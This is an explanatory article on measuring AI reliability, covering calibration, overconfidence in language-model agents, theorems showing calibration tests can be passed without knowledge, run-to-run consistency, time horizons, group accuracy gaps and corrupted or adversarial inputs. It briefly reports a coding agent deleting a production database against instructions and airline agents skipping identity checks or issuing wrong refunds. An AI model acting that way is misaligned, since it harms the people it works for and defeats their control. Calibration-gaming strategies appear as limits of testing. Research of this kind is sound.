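p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected squared difference between a forecaster's stated confidence *c* and the outcome is lowest when *c* equals *p*, her actual probability of being right. Some other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score used the absolute difference instead, she would do best to state 100% whenever *p* was above one half. The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't prevent misreporting either. A forecaster who can tell easy scans from hard ones, and is right on 96% of them overall, could get a perfect ECE by hiding that knowledge and stating 96% every time.

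### Overconfident networks and changed inputs

Early neural networks were often well calibrated on questions with two possible answers. Guo and colleagues found that later ones were not. They compared a five-layer network with a 1998 design to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

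Guo and colleagues suggest a mechanism, though they do not claim to have proved that it is the cause. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct category. Once the network classifies nearly all the training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training score by pushing its confidence closer to 100%. In one run, the error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Larger networks have more capacity to overfit in this way.

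The repair they recommend is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number, which engineers choose using examples kept out of training. Dividing by a number above one lowers the confidence without changing which category comes first, so the accuracy stays the same.

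This method assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to recalibrate the classifier. If the extra bedside scans from the hospital's new ward lower its accuracy to 93%, a classifier that still states 96% confidence is overconfident by three points. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many methods on classification problems under such shifts and found that calibration generally deteriorated as the shift grew, even for methods that were well calibrated on ordinary test data. Confidence scores therefore tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, when users most need a warning.

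### Language models and agents in 2025 and 2026

A language model's confidence can be read from the probability it computes for each word or part of a word it produces, or from the percentage it states when a user asks for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, objects that the stated percentage is just more generated text. On this view, the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right.

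According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models have also been badly overconfident on hard questions, but some have improved. The company Scale asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence on each question of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. The o1 model of December 2024 had an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%. Its successor, o3, had an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 20%. Scale's measure of calibration error, which gives extra weight to large gaps, fell from 83% to 34%.

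Agents are a harder case because they use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 tasks that required changes to several files in a software project. Another agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

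| Model | Mean estimate after the work | Actual success | AUC after the work | AUC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last column comes from agents that saw only the task and the existing code. They told successes from failures slightly better than the reviewers, who also saw the finished solution. With 100 tasks the difference could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a tidy solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after review of a neat solution, but the solution failed.

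Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the GPT model's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it was no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates cut the error to 0.01. Because rescaling preserves the order of the estimates, discrimination stayed near chance, and the rescaled reviewer closely resembles the classifier that always gives 96%. For the other two models, searching for bugs lowered confidence more on bad solutions than on good ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

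Other work on agents has also found overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks, of which the agents completed only 31% successfully. By the end, average confidence had dropped to 65% and the calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. At both points the error nearly equaled the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if confidence was too high in virtually every bin. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three of its methods for eliciting confidence scores, but describes the scores as useful for ranking. Kaddour and colleagues' results are less encouraging about ranking, at least in difficult programming work.

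A model's internal activity may contain better information about its likely errors than its stated confidence does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways of predicting whether an agent would succeed in nine combinations of model and task environment. A method that uses the model's internal representations had the best AUC and Brier score in all nine, while word probabilities were worst at distinguishing successes from failures. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by intervening on them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that extracts a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers its stated confidence towards that estimate.

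Customers of commercial models usually cannot see these internal signals, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University asked agents how confident they were. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which also covers consistency, robustness and safety, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 questions that may require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent serves customers of a simulated airline. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

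Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both sets of tasks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear progress and got worse in some of the newest models. The Princeton team's results for three models on the airline tasks illustrate the progress on τ-bench. They come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The leaderboard subtracts errors from one so that higher is better, but the table gives the errors themselves, so lower is better. The table's last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster that always states the model's overall accuracy.

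| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Even GPT-5.5 barely matches the constant forecast. The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the exact accuracy, which nobody knows in advance, but the comparison shows how little the stated confidence adds. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models on the airline tasks, accuracy hardly rose when they kept only the most confident answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. The researchers excluded tasks with known errors, which left only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

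The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page reports results for 15 agents on GAIA. The most accurate agent got 79% of the tasks right but had the lowest AUC, at 0.57. The least accurate agent got 13% right and had the worst calibration, but its AUC was 0.73. One agent had both a low calibration error (0.03) and a high AUC (0.80). Based on the published figures, at least 12 of the 15 agents would have had a better Brier score if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every task.

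Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to anticipate in the airline tasks, because the agent has a limited set of actions and a simulated customer who may react to mistakes. On the open web, an agent can follow a bad source without any such reaction to signal the mistake. They warn that a well-calibrated agent may seem more reliable than it is if its confidence is not a guide to which tasks it will fail.

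### How to pass a calibration test without knowledge

The classifier that always gives 96% stays calibrated only if 96% is a good estimate of its overall accuracy and that accuracy does not change. One might hope that a forecaster who stays calibrated through every change must know something about what she forecasts. A theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982 seems to support this.

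Dawid considered a weather forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days and updates it by Bayes' rule. He proved that, according to her own probabilities, she is certain to be calibrated in the long run. If she is badly calibrated, something she considered practically impossible has happened, which is a good reason to doubt her model of the weather. The theorem does not show that a calibrated forecaster has a good model.

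Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without any model of the weather. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if she picks her forecast partly at random, and Nature has to choose the weather before seeing the pick, she can be calibrated on any sequence of weather.

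Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain only as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value she keeps a tally, which is the number of wet days that followed that forecast minus the number it implied. If she forecast 60% on ten days and it rained on nine of them, the tally for 60% is +3. If she forecast 70% on ten other days and it rained on six, the tally for 70% is −1.

The tally for 0% can never be negative, and the tally for 100% can never be positive. So either some value must have a tally of zero, or the tally must switch from positive to negative between two neighbouring values. If she finds a zero, she announces that value. Otherwise she chooses at random between the two neighbours, favouring the one whose tally is closer to zero. In the example, she announces 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4.

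If it rains, the tally she used goes up by 0.4 or 0.3. If it stays dry, the tally goes down by 0.6 or 0.7. Multiplying each change by the existing tally and by its probability shows whether the tallies are drifting away from zero:

rain: 1/4 × 3 × 0.4 + 3/4 × (−1) × 0.3 = 0.075

no rain: 1/4 × 3 × (−0.6) + 3/4 × (−1) × (−0.7) = 0.075

The result is the same in both cases, so Nature gains nothing from either choice. The small remaining drift comes from the 10-point steps between forecasts, and a finer scale reduces it. Over a long period, the tallies stay small compared with the number of days, which is all that calibration requires. The argument follows a later proof by Foster, which Carvajal (2009) simplified in *Statistical Calibration*.

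The forecaster used only her own past forecasts and the past weather. The method takes time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that in general the error shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so she needs about four times as many days to halve it.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a stricter test does not solve the problem. The result covers any rule that assigns a pass or a fail based on the forecasts and the outcomes, as long as it does not reject a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For every such test, an ignorant forecaster can produce forecasts that will pass on any sequence of outcomes.

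The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature used to choose the outcomes, she could state them and pass, because the test does not reject the truth. So she has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. A minimax theorem then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that works against all of them, so she does not need to know which one Nature is using. Eran Shmaya later extended the result to a very broad class of tests on infinite sequences.

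These theorems concern what passing a calibration test can prove, and they do not imply that any AI company games its calibration this way. They also assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A classifier that stays fixed for a year cannot keep tallies, but a manufacturer that adjusts the stated confidence every week using the hospital's grades comes much closer to meeting this assumption. A hospital can block the method by recording the confidence for all 1,000 scans before it reveals any grades. The manufacturer could still pass by correctly guessing the overall accuracy and stating it as the confidence for every answer.

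### Tests that require more than calibration

Tests of experts are meant to reveal whether a forecaster is informed, but *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature rarely specifies what anyone gains from knowing this. A hospital, for example, gains if an AI system's stated confidence helps it choose which scans to check. For that purpose, it can use a score that rewards sorting cases.

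Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score for this reason. In their example, it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, and another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25, a difference due entirely to the refinement score.

This does not contradict Sandroni's theorem, because some truthful forecasters cannot achieve a low Brier score. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair cannot expect to score below 0.25 on its tosses. Likewise, a hospital with easy scans will see better scores than one with hard scans. Brier scores are therefore a fair way to compare forecasters on the same cases, but no particular score is proof of knowledge.

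Foster and Hart also show that an outsider can repair poor calibration by replacing each value a forecaster uses with the share of correct outcomes that has followed it so far. In the long run, this reduces the calibration score to zero without worsening the refinement score. The hospital could do this for the classifier that gives 99% or 80%. It could do nothing comparable for the classifier that always gives 96%, because a single value does not sort the cases.

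Two papers from 2008 test forecasters against each other. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein assume that one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. This test identifies the informed forecaster with high probability after a fixed number of cases, unless the uninformed forecaster's predictions are nearly always close to the informed one's.

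The hospital could apply this test to two products that give the same answers but state different confidence levels. Suppose the first gives 97.5% on the 800 easier scans and 90% on the other 200, while the second always gives 96%. The year's results are about 12,000 times more probable under the first product's figures, so the test clearly favours it. But the test would favour the constant 96% over the original classifier, which gives 99% and 80%, by a factor of nearly 80. The original classifier separates easier scans from harder ones as well as the first product does, but it does not state the true probabilities, so the test's assumption fails and the test favours the less useful product.

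In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart check whether each forecaster remains calibrated when the tester sorts the cases by what the others forecast. The rival product is calibrated overall but fails this check, because it gives 96% on the 200 scans where the other product gives 90%, and only 90% of those answers are correct. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one will fail for all but an exceptional set of the possible processes generating the outcomes. The basic test doesn't guarantee this when no informed forecaster takes part. Feinberg and Stewart offer a modified version that several ignorant forecasters cannot all manipulate at once, but it also rejects some forecasters who know the true probabilities.

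A hospital with only one product can't sort its cases by a rival's forecasts, but it can sort them by other features, such as the type of scan. In the original example, the classifier was right on 98% of scans of standing patients and 88% of bedside scans. A constant confidence of 96% is therefore two percentage points too low for standing patients and eight too high for bedside scans, and testing calibration separately for each group would reveal both errors. Computer scientists call calibration across many overlapping groups multicalibration.

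A system can pass such a test only if its confidence reflects the differences between the groups, so a constant forecast is much less likely to succeed. The test requires no informed rival, but someone has to choose the groups and grade enough cases in each. The theorems also still apply, because forecasters who learn from each outcome can use randomised methods to stay calibrated on every group in a list. A pass supports the classifier's stated confidence on bedside scans in general, but the classifier could still be overconfident on bedside scans from one faulty machine that nobody tested separately.

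## What an average accuracy leaves out

If a hospital runs the same scan through an ordinary image classifier twice, it will normally get the same answer. A system built on a language model may give two different answers, because such models usually choose their words partly by chance. Two systems can therefore have the same accuracy even though one repeats the same errors and the other makes errors that vary from run to run.

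### Two systems with the same 96%

Suppose a fixed-error system always fails on the same 40 of the hospital's 1,000 scans and gets the other 960 right. A random-error system has a 4% chance of failing on any scan each time it runs. Both are about 96% accurate.

A radiologist who runs every scan through the fixed-error system twice learns nothing from the second run, because the two answers always agree and all 40 errors remain. With the random-error system, the two answers will differ on about 77 scans (2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7%). If she reads those 77 herself and accepts the other answers, fewer than two errors will remain on average. If she has no time to read scans, she can run each one three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the expected number of errors from 40 to about 5.

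The fixed-error system has a different advantage because it always fails on the same cases. If all 40 scans came from one faulty portable machine, and the system failed on everything from that machine, the hospital could send that machine's scans to a radiologist and rely on the system for the rest. A user who has checked an answer and found it correct also knows that the system will get the same case right next time. If an office uses an AI system for the same task on 30 days, the chance of 30 correct results is 96% with the fixed-error system and 0.96³⁰, or about 29%, with the random-error system.

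### The Princeton study of agents

Real systems fall between these two extremes. Rabanser and colleagues, whose results on confidence appeared earlier, also measured where the 15 models fall as agents on GAIA's research questions and τ-bench's airline tasks. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics. They use "reliability" to mean more than the probability of a correct output.

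| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
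| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

To measure consistency, the researchers ran every task five times. If *T* is the number of tasks and *p_t* is the share of successful runs on task *t*, then outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The fixed-error system would score 1, and the random-error system would average about 0.88 over five runs. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results.

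An agent can be consistent and still fail most tasks. On GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 13% of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79%, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives both an outcome consistency of 0.84. The weaker agent mostly failed the same tasks every time.

Each robustness metric compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy, and counts any improvement as 1:

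R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1)

In the test of rephrased instructions, another model rewrote each task as a hurried user might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA fell from about 47% to about 32%, a score of 0.69, although the tasks had the same meaning. Most agents scored close to 1 on tool faults and changed data formats. The tool-fault result is less impressive than it looks because the test software produced a fault in 20% of calls but retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. On those figures, only about 2% of calls failed for good.

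The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Across both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while their reliability scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy and small gains in reliability. The scores on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google show the pattern within one company:

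| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

A gain of 24 percentage points in accuracy cannot be compared directly with a gain of 0.04 in reliability, especially since most agents start with a robustness score above 0.9. It is fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. Between the two Pro models, the share of failed GAIA tasks halved, but the distance from perfect reliability shrank by less than a fifth. On the airline tasks, both measures fell by about half between the Flash models. The finding is therefore much stronger for GAIA's open-ended questions than for the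 airline tasks. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but carried them out in a different order. The amount of time and computing they used also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

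The study covers ordinary faults and variations but no deliberate attacks. The researchers chose equal weights for the overall score but invite users to change them, since someone who wants fresh ideas from a chatbot has little use for consistency. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Where possible, the researchers minimised the randomness in the models' choice of words. Commercial products may use other settings, so their behaviour could be less consistent than the scores suggest. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules, and its errors affect the safety scores. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post by the researchers, calls the findings "tentative at this stage".

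### Once in five tries, or five times out of five

Developers use two measures to describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* tries, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all *k*. For the fixed-error system, both are 96% however many tries it gets. For the random-error system, pass@5 is almost 100% and pass^5 is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. The gap is much larger for an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, which has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%.

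The difference between the two measures is the share of tasks with mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues do not report this gap, but their consistency scores allow an estimate. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 63% for accuracy and 0.60 for outcome consistency. Each task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point of consistency, so between 42% and 63% of the tasks must have had mixed results. Two of GPT-5.5's runs on the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, with an outcome consistency of 0.84, the gap was between 17 and 25 percentage points.

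Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 directly for 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need improvement.

The right measure depends on whether someone can recognise a right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 measures how often she can get a working version. An airline whose agent issues refunds without review can't choose among several attempts, and customers with identical claims may receive different decisions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

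### How the required success rate changes the length of a task

An average also combines short tasks with long ones, and agents fail more often on long ones. The research organisation METR measures this with time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues recorded how long skilled people needed for a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

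In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so a user who needed the higher success rate had to give it tasks about a quarter as long. Systems can also rank differently on the two horizons. In METR's estimates from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes versus 2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes versus 32 minutes).

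The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a flatter curve, so its success rate fell less on long tasks, but it failed more often on short ones. If the same curves held at a required success rate of 95%, the horizons would shrink to about 2 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These figures are only extrapolations, and at such high success rates a few badly designed short tasks could change the result a great deal.

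Even an 80% horizon is an average over different tasks of the same length. An agent might solve four out of five tasks every time and always fail the fifth, or it might solve each task on four out of five attempts. A user would need to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out which.

### Accuracy for different groups

A system can also be accurate for most people but much less accurate for a particular group. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's program was right on 93.7% of the photographs. It made no errors on men with lighter skin, but it misclassified 20.8% of women with darker skin. The worst of the three programs misclassified 34.7% of these women.

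Overall accuracy depends on each group's share of the test. Women with darker skin appeared in about 21% of the photographs. If they had appeared in only 5%, Microsoft's overall accuracy would have been about 97%, although the program would have been just as bad at classifying them.

Companies can reduce such gaps once someone measures them. In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that Microsoft's error rate for women with darker skin had fallen to 1.5%. But other products still have large gaps. In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a program that British police use to search for faces in a database. At a low threshold for declaring a match, the program wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The 5.5% figure combines a rate of 0.4% for black men with one of 9.9% for black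 women.

A hospital that wants to find such differences needs enough graded cases in each group. If its 1,000 scans include only 25 from elderly women with a certain lung disease, and the classifier is right on 24 of them, the accuracy for that group is also 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%. The hospital would need more of these scans before it could say the classifier works equally well for these patients.

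Accuracy can also differ between groups of tasks. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, and Rabanser and colleagues found that every model did worse on harder questions. The gap between strong and weak models was much wider at the hardest level, so a comparison based mainly on easy questions would understate it.

### Severity and frequency

Suppose two classifiers each check 1,000 scans for pneumonia. The first misses 4 cases and raises 36 false alarms, while the second misses 36 cases and raises 4 false alarms. Both are 96% accurate. If the hospital considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first classifier's errors are as bad as 76 false alarms and the second's are as bad as 364.

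Agents can cause a wider range of harm than systems that only give answers, because they can also change things. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little damage but a few are catastrophic. A short test may include none of the catastrophic failures, so the average severity it measures can be far below the true average.

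An agent can also break a rule and still complete its task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The task counts as a success because the customer is genuine, but an impostor could have changed the booking the same way. The researchers therefore used their AI judge to check the full record of each airline conversation for rule violations. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

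The study's safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in a task counts. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model broke a rule in 64% of its airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 1 − 0.64 × 0.70, or about 0.55.

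Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score is itself based on an average, so it has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. On this scale, deleting a company's database counts the same as four minor violations in separate tasks. A company that records frequency and severity separately can tell the two agents apart and decide how much worse a deleted database would be.

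## Corrupted inputs

A classifier can also make mistakes because its inputs are corrupted. If a clerk files an X-ray under another patient's name, or a failing detector covers the image with noise, even an excellent classifier may give the wrong answer for the patient. The accuracy in the hospital's record therefore depends partly on how many scans were misfiled or damaged.

### How the share of corrupted inputs changes accuracy

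Let *c* be the share of corrupted inputs, a₀ the accuracy on sound inputs and a₁ the accuracy on corrupted ones. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

A = (1 − c)a₀ + c·a₁

Suppose the hospital's classifier is right on 98% of sound scans and 48% of corrupted ones. In the first year, 4% of the scans are corrupted, and the accuracy is

0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 48% = 96%

In the second year a detector starts to fail, and the share of corrupted scans rises to 40%:

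0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 48% = 78%

The classifier has not changed. Its accuracy is 50 percentage points lower on corrupted scans than on clean ones, so each additional percentage point of corrupted scans lowers overall accuracy by half a point.

A hospital that tests the classifier only on uncorrupted scans will record 98% accuracy and overestimate how well it will do in everyday use. For example, Basar and colleagues found an accuracy of 81% for consolidation, but they excluded 68 of the 1,008 patients. The software's accuracy for all 1,008 could be anywhere from about 76% to 82%, depending on how it would have done on those 68.

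The opposite mistake is to grade the classifier during the second year and reject it for being right only 78% of the time. The hospital might then buy a rival product that is right on 90% of sound scans. Once the technicians repaired the detector, the rival would make five times as many errors as the classifier it replaced.

The overall figure does not reveal which kind of classifier the hospital has. All three of these have the same record when 4% of scans are corrupted:

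| Accuracy on sound scans | Accuracy on corrupted scans | Overall, 4% corrupted | Overall, 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 98% | 48% | 96% | 78% |
| 100% | 0% | 96% | 60% |

High accuracy on corrupted inputs can also be misleading. When a scan belongs to a different patient, a classifier can be right about the named patient only by coincidence. If half of all patients have pneumonia, it will be right about half the time. If only 10% have it, a classifier that reads every image perfectly will be right about the named patient in 82% of such cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

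### Faulty sensors and noisy images

Some assessment schemes treat performance on normal and corrupted inputs separately, because one figure cannot describe both. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) lists reliability in standard cases and robustness as separate risk areas. One of its examples of a serious failure is a driverless car that does not detect pedestrians because of noise in the camera image.

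Researchers usually measure robustness by deliberately damaging good images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, an influential early benchmark. It consists of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, altered in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and electronic noise, at five levels of severity. The paper compared each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the clean pictures and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors. On the altered pictures it made only about 23% fewer, so much of the progress on clean pictures had not carried over to damaged ones.

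In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran similar tests on 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers altered the images in 133 ways, counting each level of severity separately. Their main comparison covers nine of the models, each of which correctly answered between 85% and 91% of a set of mostly visual questions when the images were unaltered.

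How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much it lowered these models' accuracy. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered it by 8.1 points. Flipping the images vertically lowered it more than 39 of the 42 alterations did at their highest severity. If medical systems behave the same way, a technician who discards the scans that look worst may keep some that the system cannot read.

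An average over many alterations hides the most harmful ones. Saxena and colleagues found that the model Molmo2-8B lost only about 2 points of accuracy on average across all 133 alterations, but the worst one reduced its accuracy from 88.4% to 54.5%. The model got 40% of the questions right with no image at all, through lucky guesses and clues in the wording, so the images damaged in this way did not help it much. The nine models tested are fairly small and openly available, and larger commercial models may lose less accuracy.

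Accuracy on clean images does not predict robustness well either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which clean accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) compares two networks on images of bowel tissue. The smaller one, ResNet-18, was right on 90.7% of clean images, but its chance of a correct answer under random motion blur was 40.2%. The larger one was more accurate on clean images, but its chance under the same blur was only 40.7%.

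The evidence on chest X-rays is mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) added simulated detector noise to X-rays and found that networks for telling diseases apart still performed fairly well overall. But when a network had to distinguish air around the lung from lung tissue that had failed to inflate, its AUC fell by 0.355, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. Networks that trace the outline of the lungs failed almost completely under severe electronic noise. The harshest settings are stress tests, however, and one simulates 10 photons per pixel, compared with 1,000 in a realistic low-dose image. Jiu and colleagues also cite a study in which added noise did not significantly reduce the detection of pneumonia.

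A hospital therefore can't take a value for a₁ from a published benchmark. It needs to know which faults its own machines produce, how often they occur, and how well the classifier performs on inputs with those faults.

### Adversarial examples

Random noise is unrelated to a classifier's particular weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier will get it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich state the difference as one between an average and a minimum. If *k* is a random corruption and δ is any sufficiently small change to the input, then

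robustness to corruption = average over k of P( f(k(X)) = Y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over δ of P( f(X + δ) = Y )

A classifier's accuracy can be high on average but very low in the worst case. According to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), earlier work had proved that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

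In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. An ordinary network was right on 95.2% of the original pictures and 3.5% of the adversarial ones. A network they trained to resist such changes was right on 87.3% and 45.8%. By the formula for *A*, the resistant network has the better overall accuracy only if more than about 16% of the inputs are adversarial.

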